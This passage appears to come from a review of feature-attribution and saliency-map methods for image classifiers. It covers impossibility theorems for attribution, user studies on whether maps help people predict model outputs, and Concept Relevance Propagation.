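*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general for attribution methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear means that if a model only adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. This property extends the one-pixel example to larger images, because adding the same function of all the other pixels to both $f$ and $g$ leaves their maps identical.

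The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about, as a black image usually does. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere, as ReLU networks of moderate size are.

The user wants to decide between two hypotheses about the model, for example that its score rises or that it falls as a pixel gets brighter within some range. They may apply any rule they like to the attribution. But Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any attribution value, the class contains a model that has both. There is therefore a rising model and a falling model with the same attribution, and the rule must treat them alike. If it answers "falling" with probability $p$, it is right about the falling model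 with probability $p$ and right about the rising one with probability $1 - p$. It follows that

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

where sensitivity is the rule's worst-case chance of being right about a falling model, and specificity is its worst-case chance of being right about a rising one. Tossing a coin without looking at the map also gives a total of 1.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that networks trained on real data mislead people this often. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for a simple family of one-variable polynomials with a random coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They then tested trained networks on handwritten digits, clothing pictures and the CIFAR-10 photographs, changing one pixel at a time by up to 10% of its range. They used the attributions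 to predict whether brightening the pixel would raise the output more than darkening it, and whether the pixel had an unusually large effect. On images, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME were all close to chance. On tables of data, such as credit applications, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than chance.

The image results have little bearing on how people usually read saliency maps, because people look at regions and a single pixel rarely matters much. Bilodeau and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of features, but their image experiments tested only individual pixels. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, which applies even to very simple functions when one group of features is correlated. It also proves a positive result for methods that attribute the output to groups of features instead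 of single ones.

### What the theorem leaves possible

The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects whether a model is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. In the example, the slopes at 0.6 are 1 for $f$ and $h$ and −1 for $g$, which correctly separates the rising models from the falling one. For a larger change, such as darkening the pixel to 0.2, the slope of $g$ predicts a score of 1.0, but the actual score is 0.4.

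Linear models are also exempt, because most attribution methods describe them correctly.

For other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input many times and recording the output. This is guaranteed to work if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. In their example, a watermark appears in ten pixels, and a user wants to know whether changing those pixels by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 evaluations of the model would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the method is impractical for mapping a whole photograph.

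A more specific question can take much less computation to answer. A user who only wants to know how removing the entire watermark from one image affects the output needs two model evaluations, one with the watermark and one without, although the result may depend on what replaces it. Bilodeau and colleagues likewise conclude that users should define their question precisely before choosing a method.

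### Predicting a model's output from its maps

If maps explain a model, people who have studied them should be better at predicting what it will do with new images. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* with 64 participants with a technical background. Participants predicted whether a VGG16 network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, they could study 12 similar examples with the network's results. Half also saw LRP maps for the examples, but nobody saw a map for the photograph itself.

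Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without (p = 0.045). The maps did not affect participants' confidence. Showing the network's classification scores had no significant effect on accuracy.

Even the higher figure is low. The network detected the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, 6 times correctly and 4 times wrongly, so someone who always answered "yes" would have scored 71%. The participants didn't know these proportions, but the comparison shows how little they had learned about the network.

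Across all participants, accuracy was 79.4% when the network had correctly detected an animal, 46.9% when it had detected one that wasn't there, and 36.7% when it had missed one. The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for the two errors, 49.2% and 43.8%, apparently counting only participants who saw maps. If so, nearly all the benefit of the maps came from photographs that the network got wrong. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that their design doesn't support firm conclusions about each type of outcome.

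The maps did change what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. Among those who saw maps, 84% of the listed features were things a map can highlight, such as ears, legs or an outline. Among those who saw no maps, the share was 55%, and they mentioned the background or colour more often. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that maps may draw attention away from properties such as contrast and lighting, which affect the output but have no particular location. Maps also helped little when the network had missed an animal, because they usually highlighted very little in those cases.

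This study doesn't isolate what a faithful map leaves unexplained, because its maps may have been inaccurate. It used LRP's αβ rule with α = 2 and β = 1, and Sixt and colleagues found that LRP loses most of its dependence on the network's upper layers at this setting.

In a larger 2022 study, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues compared six methods by testing 1,150 participants recruited online. Each participant saw five images with the model's predictions and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the model's output for seven new images without maps, and did this twice more with other images. One control group saw maps of visual salience instead.

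There were three tasks, each with two classes:

- In the first, a network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass.
- In the second, a network distinguished leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by overall shape.
- In the third, an ImageNet network often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

In the first and third tasks, the network had misclassified half of the images, so participants couldn't do well just by recognising the animal. The table gives each group's accuracy relative to a group without maps, combined over the three rounds. Bold marks a statistically significant improvement.

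| Maps shown | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual salience (control) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient×Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The first task is good evidence for the defenders. In the last round, participants who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 84% of the outputs correctly, compared with 63% for those without maps. Participants needed little more than location, because a map that marked the background instead of the animal revealed the network's rule. None of the methods helped participants predict the outputs for the foxes.

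Colin and colleagues found that maps tended to be more useful when the highlighted regions looked more different between the two classes. If a network uses the ears for both kinds of fox, a participant who knows this still has to find out whether it responds to their width, their outline or something else. The maps for the foxes, which did not help participants, were no less faithful, as measured by deleting the highlighted pixels, and no more complex than those for the other tasks. In the two tasks where maps helped, some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful.

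That explanation is plausible, but it rests on a correlation across only three tasks, which also used different networks and images. The participants were not experts, and each saw only 15 examples in a session of a few minutes. A specialist with more time might learn more from the same maps.

In *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) also conclude from a series of experiments that saliency maps provide too little information to explain a network's accuracy, the relationship between classes or modifications to the images. Explaining accuracy is a lot to expect of a map for a single output, since accuracy is a property of a network over many images. The relationship between classes is closer to what the participants in the fox task lacked, because they needed to know what distinguished one fox from the other.

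### Splitting a map by internal feature

One response to these findings is to show which of a network's internal features made each region relevant. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) does this by changing the backward pass of LRP. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) starts from the chosen class as usual. At a hidden layer, it keeps the relevance of one channel and sets the relevance of the others to zero, then continues to the pixels to produce a separate map for that channel.

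If all the relevance passes through the chosen layer, the channel maps add up to the ordinary map:

$$R(x \mid c) = \sum_k R(x \mid c, k)$$

Here $c$ is the class and $k$ runs over the channels. The equation holds because LRP divides each unit's relevance in the same proportions however much the unit receives.

For the beach photograph, suppose a model has one channel that responds to red and another that responds to round shapes. With invented numbers, the relevance could divide as follows for the two questions about the ball:

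| Question | Channel | Ball | Sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the ball? | Red | 4 | 0 |
| What colour is the ball? | Round | 1 | 1 |
| What shape is the ball? | Red | 1 | 0 |
| What shape is the ball? | Round | 4 | 1 |

The ordinary map gives 5 to the ball and 1 to the sand for both questions. The channel maps show that the first answer depended mostly on redness and the second mostly on roundness.

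In a real network, nobody knows in advance what a channel responds to. To find out, Achtibat and colleagues search a collection of images for those in which the channel is most relevant to a prediction, and display only the relevant parts of each. They choose images by relevance because a channel can be strongly active without contributing much to the output.

One CRP example closely matches Rudin's complaint. A network estimated the ages of three people, and the ordinary maps marked the area around the eyes in all three photographs. According to the CRP analysis, the network had responded to large irises in a young child, more visible whites of the eyes in a young adult, and heavy wrinkles in a person over 60.

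In another example, a network identified a bird as a northern flicker. The ordinary map put most of the relevance on the head, including the black eye and a red stripe, but it didn't show whether their colour or shape mattered. CRP separated channels for red spots, black eyes and dotted plumage, and the dotted texture was the most relevant feature. The method can also trace a channel back to earlier ones. In a photograph of a bee-eater, a channel that Achtibat and colleagues call "animal on branch" drew on channels for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

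These examples show what CRP can add, but not how often its explanations are correct. Achtibat and colleagues named the channels and acknowledge that the names are subjective. They also report that CRP had advantages over several kinds of ordinary saliency map in their user study. Some of them had developed LRP, so an independent study would be stronger evidence, particularly if it used a hard case such as the foxes.

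CRP also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the underlying LRP rule distributes relevance correctly, because splitting an inaccurate map produces inaccurate parts. The second is that each channel stands for something a person can recognise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal computations of neural networks, reports that individual units often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts. A channel named "red spot" might therefore respond to something else in other images.

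In their survey, Barez and colleagues also consider input attribution, the family of methods that includes saliency maps, helpful for triage, debugging and initial audits, but insufficient on its own to explain a model's internal computation. Their section on the topic is short, and they base their doubts on earlier findings, including those of Adebayo and colleagues, rather than new tests.

Studying a model's internal mechanisms can't easily replace attribution. It takes much more computing and researcher time, its explanations are often incomplete, and finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee that anyone can control the behaviour it produces. The two approaches can be combined. A researcher uses attribution to locate the input features that seem to matter, then removes those features to test whether they affect the output.
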